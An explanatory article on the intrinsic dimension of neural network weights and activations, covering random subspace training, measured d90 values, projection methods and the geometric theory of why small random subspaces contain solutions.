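# Intrinsic dimension of neural network weights and representations

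## What the two dimensions count

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of variables needed to specify a position in the set. For example, you can locate a milestone on a winding road by its distance along the road alone, although a map gives it two coordinates. Neural network researchers use the term for two quantities. The intrinsic dimension of a network's weights is roughly the number of independent conditions that training has to satisfy before the network does a task well. The intrinsic dimension of its activations is the number of variables needed to describe its internal activity as the inputs change. Both are often much smaller than the size of the network, and researchers have taken them as evidence of how far a network can be compressed and how much structure it has.

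### Weights, loss and activations

A neural network is a function built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds the products and one more adjustable number, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer, called its activations, are the inputs to the next. The adjustable numbers are the weights. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as essentially one configuration of billions of them. Training usually starts with random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples.

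The parameter count, D, is the number of weights. One complete setting of the weights is a list of D numbers, or a point in a space with D axes. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of all such points weight space. Each point has a loss, so the loss forms a landscape over weight space, with valleys where the network does well. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, point out that the dataset and architecture fully determine this landscape, and training only moves the weights across it. The low-loss set is the part of weight space where the network performs at least as well as a chosen standard.

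A subspace is the set of points one can reach by moving along a few fixed directions and their combinations. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. Strictly, a subspace passes through the origin, but researchers who study neural networks often measure movement from the starting weights instead and still call the set a subspace. A manifold may bend, but a small enough patch of it looks flat, so it has a dimension too. The surface of a ball, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold. Codimension is the dimension of the surrounding space minus the dimension of the set. A wire stretched across a room has codimension 2, and two equations specify where it runs. In well-behaved cases, the codimension equals the number of independent equations that define the set.

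### Ten sums

Li and colleagues introduce the intrinsic dimension of a task with a toy problem that involves no network. The problem has 1,000 numbers, divided into ten blocks of 100. The numbers in the first block must sum to 1, those in the second to 2, and so on up to 10. The loss is the squared error added up over the ten blocks, so it is zero only when all ten sums are right.

To see how large the set of solutions is, start at any solution, raise one number in a block and lower another number in the same block by the same amount. The sum does not change and the loss stays at zero. Within a block, 99 numbers can take any values at all provided the hundredth makes up the difference, which gives 99 independent directions of free movement per block and 990 in total. Only ten directions remain, one for each block, in which all the numbers of the block rise together and spoil its sum. The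 solutions therefore form a flat 990-dimensional plane inside a 1,000-dimensional space. Li and colleagues define the intrinsic dimension, d, as the codimension of this plane. With s for the dimension of the solution set,

D = d + s

and here 1,000 = 10 + 990. The 10 is the number of constraints, or in their words "the number of things one needs to get right".

Random subspace training can also find the 10, without the algebra. It starts at a random point and looks for a solution by moving only along d random directions, so each required sum becomes one linear equation in d unknowns. With probability 1, the ten equations have no solution when d is below 10 and exactly one when d is 10. Li and colleagues ran this search and first found solutions at d = 10, as expected. Nobody can write down the constraints for a real network, so researchers measure d90, the smallest d at which random subspace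 training reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

The toy equation carries over very well to networks when they fit the data exactly. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) treats each training example as one equation, which requires the network's output on that input to equal the label. If the network has smooth activation functions, a single output and more weights than the N examples, then its zero-loss set is a manifold of dimension D − N, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. (The set could be empty, but Cooper rules this out for a class of networks whose last hidden layer has at least N units.) The solutions lie on a curved surface instead of the toy problem's flat plane, but the dimension count is the same, with d = N.

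The equation does not strictly hold under the looser 90% standard. If a network exceeds the standard by some margin, any small enough change to its weights leaves it good enough, so the low-loss set has dimension D and codimension zero. The measure d90 is therefore a practical substitute for the toy problem's d, and its value depends on the threshold the experimenter chooses.

The large term in the equation, s, measures redundancy, meaning that many weight settings or groups of units do the same work. Some redundancy comes from the architecture alone. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue changes to the weights that leave a network's outputs the same, such as swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections, or doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it. They attribute a significant part of the redundancy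 in modern models to such symmetries, but these two examples add few dimensions to s. Swapping units produces separate points, which add none, and rescaling adds one per hidden unit. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 units each needs roughly 200,000 weights to classify small images of digits, and rescaling accounts for only 400 dimensions of s. Most of the rest must come from the task, which constrains far fewer combinations of weights than the network has. A large s does not mean that solutions fill most of weight space, since Li and colleagues caution that they estimated the dimension of the solution set and not its volume.

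### A curve in three dimensions

The intrinsic dimension of a representation is measured on a trained network whose weights stay fixed. For each input, a layer of 500 units produces 500 activations, which together make one point in a space with 500 axes. The ambient dimension is therefore 500, and it depends only on the width of the layer. Ten thousand inputs produce a cloud of ten thousand points, which is the layer's representation of those inputs. The intrinsic dimension depends on the shape of this cloud.

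Suppose the cloud lies along a wire coiled like a spring. One number, the distance along the wire, gives the position of every point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Describing the spring with straight axes takes three of them, so its linear dimension is 3. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, draw the same distinction for recordings from brains, calling the linear dimension the "embedding dimension". They use the example of a ring, where a single angle locates any point, but a flat ring spans two straight directions and a warped one may span three or more. The usual tool for measuring the linear dimension is principal component analysis, which finds the straight directions of greatest variance in order. The analyst counts how many of them it takes to reach some threshold, commonly 80% of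 the total variance, so the result depends on the threshold. Estimating the intrinsic dimension of a bent shape takes other tools, such as nearest-neighbour estimators, which use the distances between a point and its closest neighbours.

Bent curves of this kind occur in language models. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the current line. They averaged the activations at an early layer separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, and within those six the averages lay along a twisting curve on which position corresponds to the count. The curve has intrinsic dimension 1 and linear dimension 6. A straight-line fit to the activations also predicted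 the count very well (R² of 0.985), so a good linear prediction is not evidence that the points lie on a straight line. They explain the bending as a compromise, since 150 separate directions would take up too much of the layer and a single direction would not keep the counts distinct enough. The intrinsic dimension of 1 describes only the count curve. Averaging removes everything else that varies in the text, so the full representation at that layer surely has a higher intrinsic dimension.

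A layer's intrinsic dimension may also be low partly because of the inputs. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes the manifold hypothesis, the idea that images, text and similar data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold despite having many raw coordinates. If the inputs vary in only a few ways, the activations they cause may vary in only a few ways too, whatever the network has learned.

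### Neither number fixes the other

The intrinsic dimension of a task is a property of a loss landscape, so it depends on the architecture, the dataset and the required level of performance. The intrinsic dimension of a representation describes one layer of one network on a particular set of inputs. Small examples show that a low value of either does not imply a low value of the other.

A network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, must output x. One hidden ReLU unit that copies x is enough. A spare unit in the same layer has an outgoing weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output. If the spare unit's incoming weights are also zero, the layer's activations lie along a line as the inputs vary, and the representation has dimension 1. If the spare unit copies y, the activations fill a square and the dimension is 2. Both networks compute the same function and belong to the same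 zero-loss set of the same loss landscape, so the intrinsic dimension of the task is the same for both.

The spare unit is a simple case of a general result. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes to the weights acts on the activations in just three ways: by adding features, duplicating them or rescaling them. They also exhibit pairs of networks that compute exactly the same function while the similarities between their activation vectors are nearly uncorrelated. (Their measurements concern these similarities and not intrinsic dimension, which is why the small example is useful.)

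Conversely, the number of constraints on the weights can grow without limit while the representation stays at dimension 1. If every input is a single number, the inputs lie on a line, and a layer's activations trace out a curve of dimension at most 1, however wide the layer is. By Cooper's theorem, exactly fitting random labels on 1,000 such inputs imposes 1,000 constraints on the weights of a large enough smooth network, and fitting 10,000 inputs imposes 10,000 constraints.

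These examples show what is possible, but training could still link the two numbers in practice. Theiss and colleagues show such a link in an idealized case. Among equivalent weight settings, choosing the one with the smallest total squared weights removes, under certain conditions, the features that contribute nothing to the output. In the example above, that choice would remove the copy of y. How close ordinary training comes to such a minimum is an empirical question.

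### Simple organization or redundancy

People care whether these numbers are low mostly because they hope a low number means a network they could understand. Here, a network has a simple organization if a few identified variables, and the rules relating them, describe its computation. The line-breaking mechanism comes close to this. Gurnee and colleagues identified variables for the number of characters so far in the line, the line's width, the characters remaining and the length of the next word. The rule is to break the line when the next word does not fit. When they substituted the activity typical of a different character count, the predicted line breaks changed. The evidence for this organization was the identified variables and the intervention, rather than a low dimension. The researchers had to sort the activations by character count to draw the curve, so they knew the variable before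 they knew its dimension.

It is hard to tell from a low intrinsic dimension alone whether it reflects simple organization or only redundancy. In the toy equation, D is fixed at 1,000, so an intrinsic dimension of 10 and 990 dimensions of redundancy in the solutions are the same fact. We therefore can't treat the small d as evidence of order and the large s as a separate matter.

Li and colleagues chose ten orderly sums as the constraints, but d would also be 10 for ten equations in which every one of the 1,000 numbers has its own random coefficient. The solutions would still form a 990-dimensional plane, although writing the problem down would take 10,000 arbitrary coefficients. In the equation D = d + s, d is the number of constraints, regardless of how simple they are to describe.

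Activations have the same ambiguity. If all 500 units of a layer carry copies of one signal, the representation has dimension 1 because 499 of the units are redundant. The signal might be a simple variable, such as a character count, or a complicated function of the input that nobody can interpret.

An absolute value of d can be more informative than its ratio to D when there is another value to compare it with. Li and colleagues found a d90 of about 750 for a network of 959,610 weights that classifies handwritten digits, and 190,000 when the same network had to memorize random labels for the same images. They scored the second case on the training images, since random labels leave nothing to generalize. Both networks have the same architecture and number of weights, so these cannot by themselves explain the gap. Most of it presumably reflects regularities linking the digits to their true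 labels. The percentages are much less informative, because by the toy equation even the network that memorizes random labels has about 80% of its dimensions free.

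## Training a network inside a random subspace

Li and colleagues obtained both of these d90 values by random subspace training. The procedure is easy to add to most training code, but the experimenter has to make several choices, some of which can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

### The procedure

Start by training the network in the ordinary way and recording its performance, which becomes the baseline. Then:

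1. Draw random starting weights by whatever method suits the network, and freeze them.
2. Choose a small d. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, scale each column to length 1, and freeze P as well. Each column is a random direction in weight space.
3. Create d adjustable numbers, all initially zero, and set the network's weights to start + P × (the d numbers).
4. Train only the d numbers, and measure performance on validation examples, which play no part in the training.
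5. Repeat with larger values of d until performance reaches 90% of the baseline, which gives d90.

Each of the d numbers multiplies one column of P, so changing it shifts all D weights at once, in proportions that stay fixed throughout training. This differs from training d of the weights and freezing the rest. To train the d numbers, the software first computes the usual gradient, a list of how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the D weights. It then multiplies this list by the transpose of P (P with its rows and columns exchanged) to get the gradient for the d numbers. A training step takes more computation than an ordinary one because it adds the multiplications by P to the usual work.

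Li and colleagues started from random weights instead of from zero for two reasons. First, standard methods for drawing starting weights put the network in a region where training tends to go well. Second, if the subspace and the low-loss set both had some structure centred on the origin or lined up with the axes, they might meet or miss each other for reasons unrelated to their dimensions, and a random start avoids this.

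The columns of P have length 1 so that a step of a given size in the d numbers moves the weights by about the same distance. The two distances would be exactly equal if the columns were also perpendicular. Li and colleagues did not enforce that, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. With 200,000 weights, two of them are typically within a fraction of a degree of a right angle. Shoaib and Li (2026), in *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks*, tested exactly perpendicular columns on a network that predicts how strongly crystals resist compression. Performance recovered with increasing d in much the same way as it did without that constraint.

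A run that reaches the threshold proves that its subspace contains a good enough solution. A failed run is less informative, because the subspace may contain no such solution or training may have failed to find one.

### Handwritten digits with 750 numbers

The main example in Li and colleagues' paper uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their network takes the 784 pixel values as inputs and has two hidden layers of 200 units each and ten outputs, one per digit. It is fully connected, so every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The first hidden layer has 784 × 200 weights and 200 biases (constants added to each unit's input), for a total of 157,000 parameters. The second has 40,200 and the output layer has 2,010, so D = 199,210.

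Performance rose steadily with d and crossed 90% of the baseline at a d of about 750, or 0.4% of D. The threshold was also about 750 for the network of 959,610 weights, which is nearly five times as large.

The result can also be used to compress the network. A file with all the weights takes up 793 kB. The subspace version can be stored as the 750 trained numbers and two random seeds, which are short numbers from which a computer can regenerate the starting weights and P exactly. This file takes up 3.2 kB, making it about 260 times smaller. The network does not run any faster, since the computer has to rebuild all 199,210 weights before using it.

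An accuracy just under 90% is poor for MNIST, so a tiny ordinary network might reach it with equally few weights. Li and colleagues tested this by training 1,000 small networks of random depth and width in the ordinary way. For fully connected networks, at most levels of performance, the smallest network that reached a given level had more weights than the number of dimensions random subspace training needed to reach it. The gap was narrower for convolutional networks, which need fewer weights because they apply the same small set to every patch of an image.

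### Choosing the random matrix

The main practical obstacle is the size of P. For the MNIST network with d = 750, P has 149 million entries and takes up about 600 MB, while the network itself takes up less than 1 MB. Li and colleagues tried three ways of projecting d numbers to D numbers.

A dense projection fills P with independent draws from a normal distribution. Its storage and computing time grow with D × d. On a network of 62,006 weights for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, this method was feasible only up to d = 1,000, which was too few dimensions to reach the threshold.

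In a sparse projection matrix, most entries are zero. Each entry is nonzero with probability 1/√D, and the nonzero entries all have the same magnitude and a random sign. In the MNIST example, a column would have about 446 nonzero entries out of 199,210. The paper's software needed 24 bytes per nonzero entry, so the whole matrix would take up about 8 MB.

The Fastfood projection avoids storing a matrix. It flips the signs of the d numbers at random, mixes them with a Hadamard transform (a fixed pattern of sums and differences that is quick to compute), shuffles them, multiplies each by a random number and mixes them again. Independent copies of this sequence are used to produce one output for each of the D weights. The effect is close to that of a dense random matrix, but storage grows only with D, and time with D log d.

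Li and colleagues timed one forward and one backward pass through each projection, with d set to 1% of D. The asterisks mark values they extrapolated because the computer ran out of memory.

| Projection | Storage grows with | D = 100,000 | D = 1 million | D = 60 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | D × d | 0.0169 s | 1.07 s* | 4,399 s* |
| Sparse | √D × d | 0.0002 s | 0.0019 s | 0.53 s* |
| Fastfood | D | 0.0181 s | 0.0195 s | 0.79 s |

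The sparse projection is the fastest of the three when it fits in memory, but only Fastfood fit at 60 million weights. The experiments generally used sparse projections for CIFAR-10 and Fastfood for larger problems.

Researchers have since found other ways to save time or memory. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) uses Kronecker products, which build a large matrix out of small ones. In a test that adapted a pretrained network to CIFAR-10, Kronecker projections gave almost the same accuracy as dense and sparse ones and took much less time than sparse or Fastfood ones. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) regenerates the entries of a dense matrix from a seed each time they are used. For a convolutional network with 19,466 weights and d = 9,831, this saved 268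 MB of storage but raised the time for one pass through the training data from 0.20 to 0.56 seconds.

It is less clear whether the type of projection affects the measured dimension. Shoaib and Li compared dense and Fastfood projections in their crystal network and found about the same threshold. But Cheng and colleagues found differences of up to a factor of two in the value of d at which half of the runs reach a target training loss. For their small convolutional network, this value was 6,144 with a projection whose entries were normally distributed and 3,072 with one related to Fastfood. For a small fully connected network, the normally distributed projection gave the lower value, 939 compared with 1,195. A comparison of two networks should therefore use the same kind of projection for both.

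Freezing P limits performance, but d counts the dimensions available to training only if P is frozen. Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 250 random directions. It reached 37% accuracy with fixed directions and 55% with new ones drawn at every step, compared with 81% for ordinary training. Drawing only two new directions at every step still gave 48% after 2.5 million steps. Over that many steps, the weights can move in far more than two dimensions, so redrawing the directions is a possible way to train networks but not a way to measure d90.

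Normally distributed entries also worked much better than uniform ones or random signs. The comparison used only redrawn directions, so it may not apply to a frozen P.

### Why 90%

Li and colleagues tried looking for the smallest d that fully matches ordinary training, but the result varied widely. It could be nearly as high as D when the baseline was very well tuned, and it was much lower when the subspace itself slightly improved performance. A network whose weights can change in only a few directions is less able to fit chance features of its training examples, so it may do better on new ones. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, subspace training with a well-chosen d gave a lower test loss than ordinary training when ordinary training had little other protection against overfitting.

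As d grows, performance climbs steeply and then levels off near the baseline. On the level part, the tiny differences in accuracy that always occur between training runs move the crossing point a long way. Li and colleagues looked at a number of these curves and chose a threshold of 90% as a compromise between good solutions and stable measurements. They expected most of their conclusions to hold for somewhat higher or lower thresholds.

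Cheng and colleagues measured how much the threshold dimension depends on the strictness of the standard for success. They counted a run as successful if its training loss came within a set margin of the loss from ordinary training, and varied this margin from 0.01 to 0.20. The threshold dimension changed by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, depending on the network and the projection. This effect is moderate but large enough to reverse the order of two networks with similar threshold dimensions.

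The meaning of the 90% threshold also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Li and colleagues used accuracy for classification, because losses are hard to compare between models. For tasks with rewards, they shifted the scale so that the lowest reward was zero. Shoaib and Li allowed a 10% shortfall on every task, including one in which the network distinguishes metals from non-metals. They scored this task by how often the network ranks a random metal above a random non-metal, so guessing scores 0.5. Their baselines were close to 0.95, so the threshold was about 0.85, and guessing alone gets more than halfway to it. This may partly explain why the metal task needed only about 5% of D, the least of their six tasks. They caution that this threshold is not equivalent to the one they used for numerical predictions.

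### The measured values

Besides image classification, Li and colleagues measured d90 for three control tasks, in which a network learns from rewards: balancing a pole on a moving cart (the inverted pendulum), making a simulated human body walk (Humanoid), and playing Pong from the screen's pixels. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

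| Task | Network | D | d90 | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 | 0.4% |
| MNIST | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 | 4.7% |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet (convolutional) | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 | over 40% |
| Inverted pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Humanoid | Fully connected | 166,673 | 700 | 0.4% |
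| Pong | Convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 | 0.6% |

Li and colleagues used these values to compare the difficulty of different tasks. By this measure, learning to walk is about as hard as recognizing digits with a fully connected network, and Pong is about as hard as CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough, because the values also depend on the training method. They trained the control tasks in the table with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move towards those that earn more reward. When they used deep Q-learning on a simpler simulation of the pole and cart, d90 was 25 instead of 4.

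The values are also less precise than they look. In different places, Li and colleagues give 290, 275 and 225 for LeNet on MNIST, 2,900 and 2,500 for LeNet on CIFAR-10, and 750 and 650 for the fully connected network on MNIST. It is probably safest to rely on little more than the first digit.

Some of this imprecision comes from the number of runs. For a set of 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, Li and colleagues trained three times at each d and took the d at which the median run crossed the threshold. The runs differed little, so in some other experiments they used a single run. They suspected that the random choice of P affects results less than the random choice of starting weights, since P contains d times as many random numbers and their effects should average out.

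A single run is not enough for noisier problems. On the Humanoid task, some runs reached the threshold at d = 400, but runs reached it reliably only at d = 700. Shoaib and Li's results on their two smallest datasets, of 1,265 and 4,764 crystals, varied so much between runs that the ranges for different networks largely overlapped. The variation persisted when d equalled D, so the subspace was not its only cause.

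Experiments by Gressmann and colleagues provide an independent check on the lower values. With 250 fixed directions, their fully connected network reached 81% of its baseline on MNIST, and their convolutional network reached 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Their networks differed from those of Li and colleagues, but these percentages fit well with d90 values of 750, 290 and 2,900.

### Ninety percent of what?

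The baseline can affect d90 more than any of the choices above. LeNet's baseline accuracy was 99% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10, so the thresholds were about 89% and 52%. The tenfold difference in d90 between the two datasets would presumably be larger if the network had to reach the same accuracy on both.

The problem is worse when the networks differ in quality. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a deeper convolutional network with about 280,000 weights and connections that skip over layers. It needed between 1,000 and 2,000 dimensions to reach 90% of LeNet's baseline, fewer than LeNet needed. To reach 90% of its own, much higher baseline, it needed between 20,000 and 50,000, so its intrinsic dimension is either lower or much higher than LeNet's, depending on the baseline. A shared accuracy target is better for finding which network solves a problem with fewer adjustable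 numbers, while a network's own baseline is appropriate for measuring how many dimensions it takes to recover what that network can do.

Shoaib and Li used each network's own baseline and found intrinsic dimensions from about 5% of D to more than half, for networks of 84,000 to 87,000 weights. In one task, predicting a crystal's band gap (which determines how well it conducts electricity), the network DimeNet++ needed 40–50% of D with the full dataset, about 20% with a quarter of the data and at most 5% with a tenth. With less data, ordinary training gave worse predictions, and a small subspace was enough to match them, so the lower percentages don't mean that the task had become simpler in any useful sense.

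A poorly trained baseline has the same effect. Cheng and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, an image classifier with 1.8 million weights, on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. Their threshold dimension was only about 400 to 600, but the baseline was only 36% accurate. When they retrained it with settings closer to those of the subspace runs, its accuracy rose substantially.

They then ran into the same problem with a ResNet of 11.2 million weights. The first measurement gave a threshold of about 6,000 dimensions, but after they retrained the baseline under matched conditions, none of the subspaces they had tested reached the new target. In a separate comparison with 45,000 training images and careful tuning of both methods, a subspace of about a million dimensions, or 9.4% of D, achieved 90.3% accuracy on test images, against 90.0% for ordinary training. That comparison used test accuracy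 instead of training loss, so it does not give a corrected threshold. It shows that a large network can do very well in a subspace much smaller than D, though perhaps not in one as small as 6,000 dimensions.

Experiments on the same dataset can also involve different tasks. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, used the 90% rule on collections of small tasks, averaging the accuracy over each collection. They divided CIFAR-10 into 100 tasks of 453 examples each and found a d90 of 200 for a convolutional network of 121,182 weights. This is less than a tenth of LeNet's 2,900, although they required a higher accuracy, 63%. Their other values for small networks ranged from 50, on tabular data and on texts converted into lists of numbers, to 1,500, on pieces of CIFAR-100, which has a hundred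 classes of photographs.

### When a run falls short

The measured dimension depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that uses gradients to change the adjustable numbers. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), steps in the downhill direction. Adam also adapts the step size separately for each number. Li and colleagues generally measured higher dimensions on MNIST with Adam than with SGD, because Adam gave better baselines and so raised the threshold. When Cheng and colleagues kept the target fixed, SGD and AdamW, a variant of Adam, needed about the same number of dimensions on a small fully connected network, but SGD needed 1.6 to 2 times as many on a small convolutional one. On the convolutional network, solutions evidently existed in subspaces where SGD usually failed to find them.

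Rotating the axes of weight space does not change the path SGD takes, but it can change Adam's, because Adam treats each axis separately. So training with Adam and a random P can differ from ordinary training even when d = D. Shoaib and Li therefore used a run with d = D as their baseline, so that the baseline and the runs with smaller d all used the same kind of projection.

The learning rate, which sets the overall size of the steps, needs tuning as well. When Cheng and colleagues searched a wider range of learning rates for their ResNet, its accuracy in the million-dimensional subspace rose by 1.6 percentage points. An experimenter who tunes the subspace runs less carefully than the ordinary network will overestimate d90.

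Small subspaces may also need more training time. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, applied the procedure to networks that learn to solve equations from physics. These networks need no labelled examples because their loss comes from the equation. For a one-dimensional problem, 10 random directions were enough to match the final loss of ordinary training with all 480 weights. Training took longer to converge in the small subspaces, so they allowed 20,000 passes to make sure it did. With a much shorter limit, they might have concluded that 10 directions were too few. For a harder problem, the twisting of an elastic disk, roughly 50 directions out of 775 gave about the same loss as ordinary training. They constructed both problems to have smooth, known solutions, which may help explain why so few directions were enough.

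Time was a much more serious constraint on ImageNet. Li and colleagues chose SqueezeNet because it is relatively small, and larger networks ran out of memory. Ordinary training reached 55.5% accuracy, so the threshold was about 50%. With d = 500,000, two-fifths of the weights, the network reached only 34.3%. Each value of d took six to seven days on four graphics processors, which left little time for longer training, repeated runs or a finer search. They concluded only that d90 is over 500,000. Even this lower bound depends on the optimizer and the training time, since a subspace of that size might contain a good enough solution that a week of training did not find.

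## Why a small random subspace can contain a solution

Li and colleagues needed only 750 random directions to train their digit classifier, but they had no theory of why so few were enough. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) explain it with a theorem in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*. Roughly, a random subspace is likely to contain a solution if the low-loss set looks large enough from the starting weights.

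### When flat sets meet

The simplest target is a flat set without edges, like the plane of solutions in the problem of the ten sums. Two random flat sets in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In ordinary three-dimensional space, a random line and a random plane meet because 1 + 2 = 3, but two random lines miss each other because 1 + 1 is less than 3.

As with the ten sums, the search needs at least one random direction for each coordinate the target fixes. A target of dimension n fixes D − n coordinates, so the threshold is D − n. With only d directions, where d is below this threshold, the search stops short, and Larsen and colleagues calculate that the remaining gap is typically proportional to √((D − n − d)/D).

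The distance from the starting point to the target affects the size of the gap but not the threshold, because flat sets without edges eventually meet, however far apart they are.

This rule fails for a real low-loss set. If the loss cutoff is above the minimum, the set has all D dimensions, so the rule would put the threshold at zero. But the set extends only a limited distance in many directions, so a random subspace can easily miss it.

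### The view from the starting weights

Larsen and colleagues compare searching a random subspace for a solution to looking at the night sky in a random direction and hoping to see the moon. The chance of success depends on the dimension of the search and on how much of the sky the moon covers, which is determined by its size and distance. The moon is about half a degree across, so a random line through the observer hits it about once in 100,000 tries, and a random plane about once in 220.

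Each low-loss point in weight space lies in some direction from the starting weights. These directions form a region on the sphere of radius 1 around the starting weights, which is the projection of the low-loss set onto the sphere. A subspace through the starting weights contains a low-loss point exactly when it intersects this region.

For subspaces of many dimensions, the useful measure of the marked region is its Gaussian width instead of its area. To calculate the width of a set S, draw a vector g of D independent numbers from the standard normal distribution. Find the two points x and y in S that are furthest apart along g, and take half the product g · (x − y). The Gaussian width is the average over all draws of g:

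w(S) = ½ E[ max g · (x − y) ]

A single point has width 0, and a solid ball of dimension n and radius r has width about r√n. The squared width can stand in for dimension because it is about n for a ball of radius 1.

In 1988 the mathematician Yehoram Gordon proved a result now known as the escape-through-a-mesh theorem. It concerns a closed set S on the unit sphere in D dimensions and a random subspace of dimension d through the centre. Let k = D − d. If k is greater than w(S)², the subspace misses S with probability at least

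1 − 3.5 exp( −(k/√(k+1) − w(S))² / 18 )

Stojnic (2013), in *Meshes that trap random subspaces*, points out that this turns a hard geometric question into a calculation about random numbers, but only covers cases where the subspace misses the set. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013), in *Living on the edge*, proved a result that covers both misses and hits when the set is convex, meaning that it has no gaps or dents. Their theorem is about cones, which are bundles of rays from a common point. Each convex cone has a "statistical dimension", which differs by at most 1 from the squared width of the set where the cone meets the sphere. A random subspace probably shares a ray with the cone if the subspace's dimension plus the cone's statistical dimension is clearly more than D, and probably does not if the sum is clearly less.

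So the rule for flat sets still works, with the squared width in place of n. If P is the projection of the low-loss set onto the sphere around the starting weights, the threshold is

d* = D − w(P)²

Larsen and colleagues call d* the threshold training dimension.

The formula agrees with the simpler rule when the target is flat. A plane of dimension n, at any distance from the starting point, covers half of the sphere in the n + 1 dimensions that the plane and the starting point span together. The squared width of this half-sphere is about n, so the threshold is again D − n.

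A ball is much harder for a random subspace to hit. If the ball has radius ρ and its centre is at distance R from the starting weights, Cheng and colleagues give a threshold dimension of about D(1 − ρ²/R²). With a radius one-tenth of the distance, the search needs 99% of all dimensions. The digit classifier needed only 0.4%. If its low-loss set were a ball, the radius would have to be 99.8% of the distance, and the random starting weights would almost touch it. It is much more plausible that the set extends a long way in most directions and is narrow in relatively few.

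The theory also explains why the change from failure to success is abrupt. For a convex target with a threshold of 750, a refined version of the theorem that Cheng and colleagues cite gives a chance of a hit below 5% at about 570 dimensions and above 95% at about 930, however large D is. In their simulations with a threshold near 114, the success rate rose from 10% to 90% over 12 or 13 dimensions, whether the whole space had 1,024 dimensions or 16,384.

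### Steep and flat directions

Near a minimum, a loss landscape often resembles a bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Larsen and colleagues work out this case. Let xᵢ be the distance from the minimum along direction i and λᵢ the curvature in that direction, so that the loss is ½ Σ λᵢxᵢ². The points with a loss of at most ε form an ellipsoid, which extends rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ) from the minimum along direction i. From a starting point at distance R, this half-length covers at least about rᵢ/√(R² + rᵢ²) on the unit sphere. Adding up the squares gives an approximate lower bound on the squared width, and so an upper bound on the threshold:

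d* ≲ Σ R²/(R² + rᵢ²) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + 2ε/R²)

Each direction adds nearly 1 to the sum if its curvature is far above the cutoff 2ε/R², and nearly 0 if it is far below. The bound is therefore a soft count of steep directions, with a cutoff that depends on the target loss and the distance.

This bound uses only the distance to the minimum and assumes the worst direction. Cheng and colleagues derive a closer estimate that accounts for direction. If the minimum is equally far away along every axis of the bowl, their estimate is the same sum with a higher cutoff, 2εD/(R²d). Here d is the estimate itself, so it has to be solved for numerically.

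For example, take a bowl with 1,000 dimensions, of which 10 have a curvature of 100 and 990 have a curvature of 0.01. Starting at distance 10, with the distance spread equally over all directions, the loss is about 50.5. The ten steep directions contribute 50 of this and the flat ones about 0.5. The two formulas then give these thresholds:

| Distance from the minimum | Target loss | Upper bound | Estimate for an equal spread |
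|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 505 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 910 | 901 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 208 | 13 |

The bowl has ten steep directions throughout, yet the estimate ranges from 10 to 901. Correcting the ten steep coordinates is enough to reach a target loss of 5. A target of 0.05 is well below the loss that the flat directions contribute at the start, so reaching it requires correcting most of the flat coordinates as well. A target of 0.5 is difficult because random directions point mostly along the flat ones. Any move that corrects the steep coordinates also pushes the weights along the flat directions, which adds loss when the target allows almost no extra. Starting at half the distance allows more added loss, and 13 dimensions are enough.

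In simulations with five patterns of curvature, the estimate of Cheng and colleagues came within 1.1% of the threshold, the dimension at which half of the subspaces succeeded. The upper bound was 1.1 to 17.5 times the threshold. The threshold also depends on the direction from the start to the minimum. It changed by up to a factor of 37 when they turned the line between the two points towards the steepest direction without changing its length.

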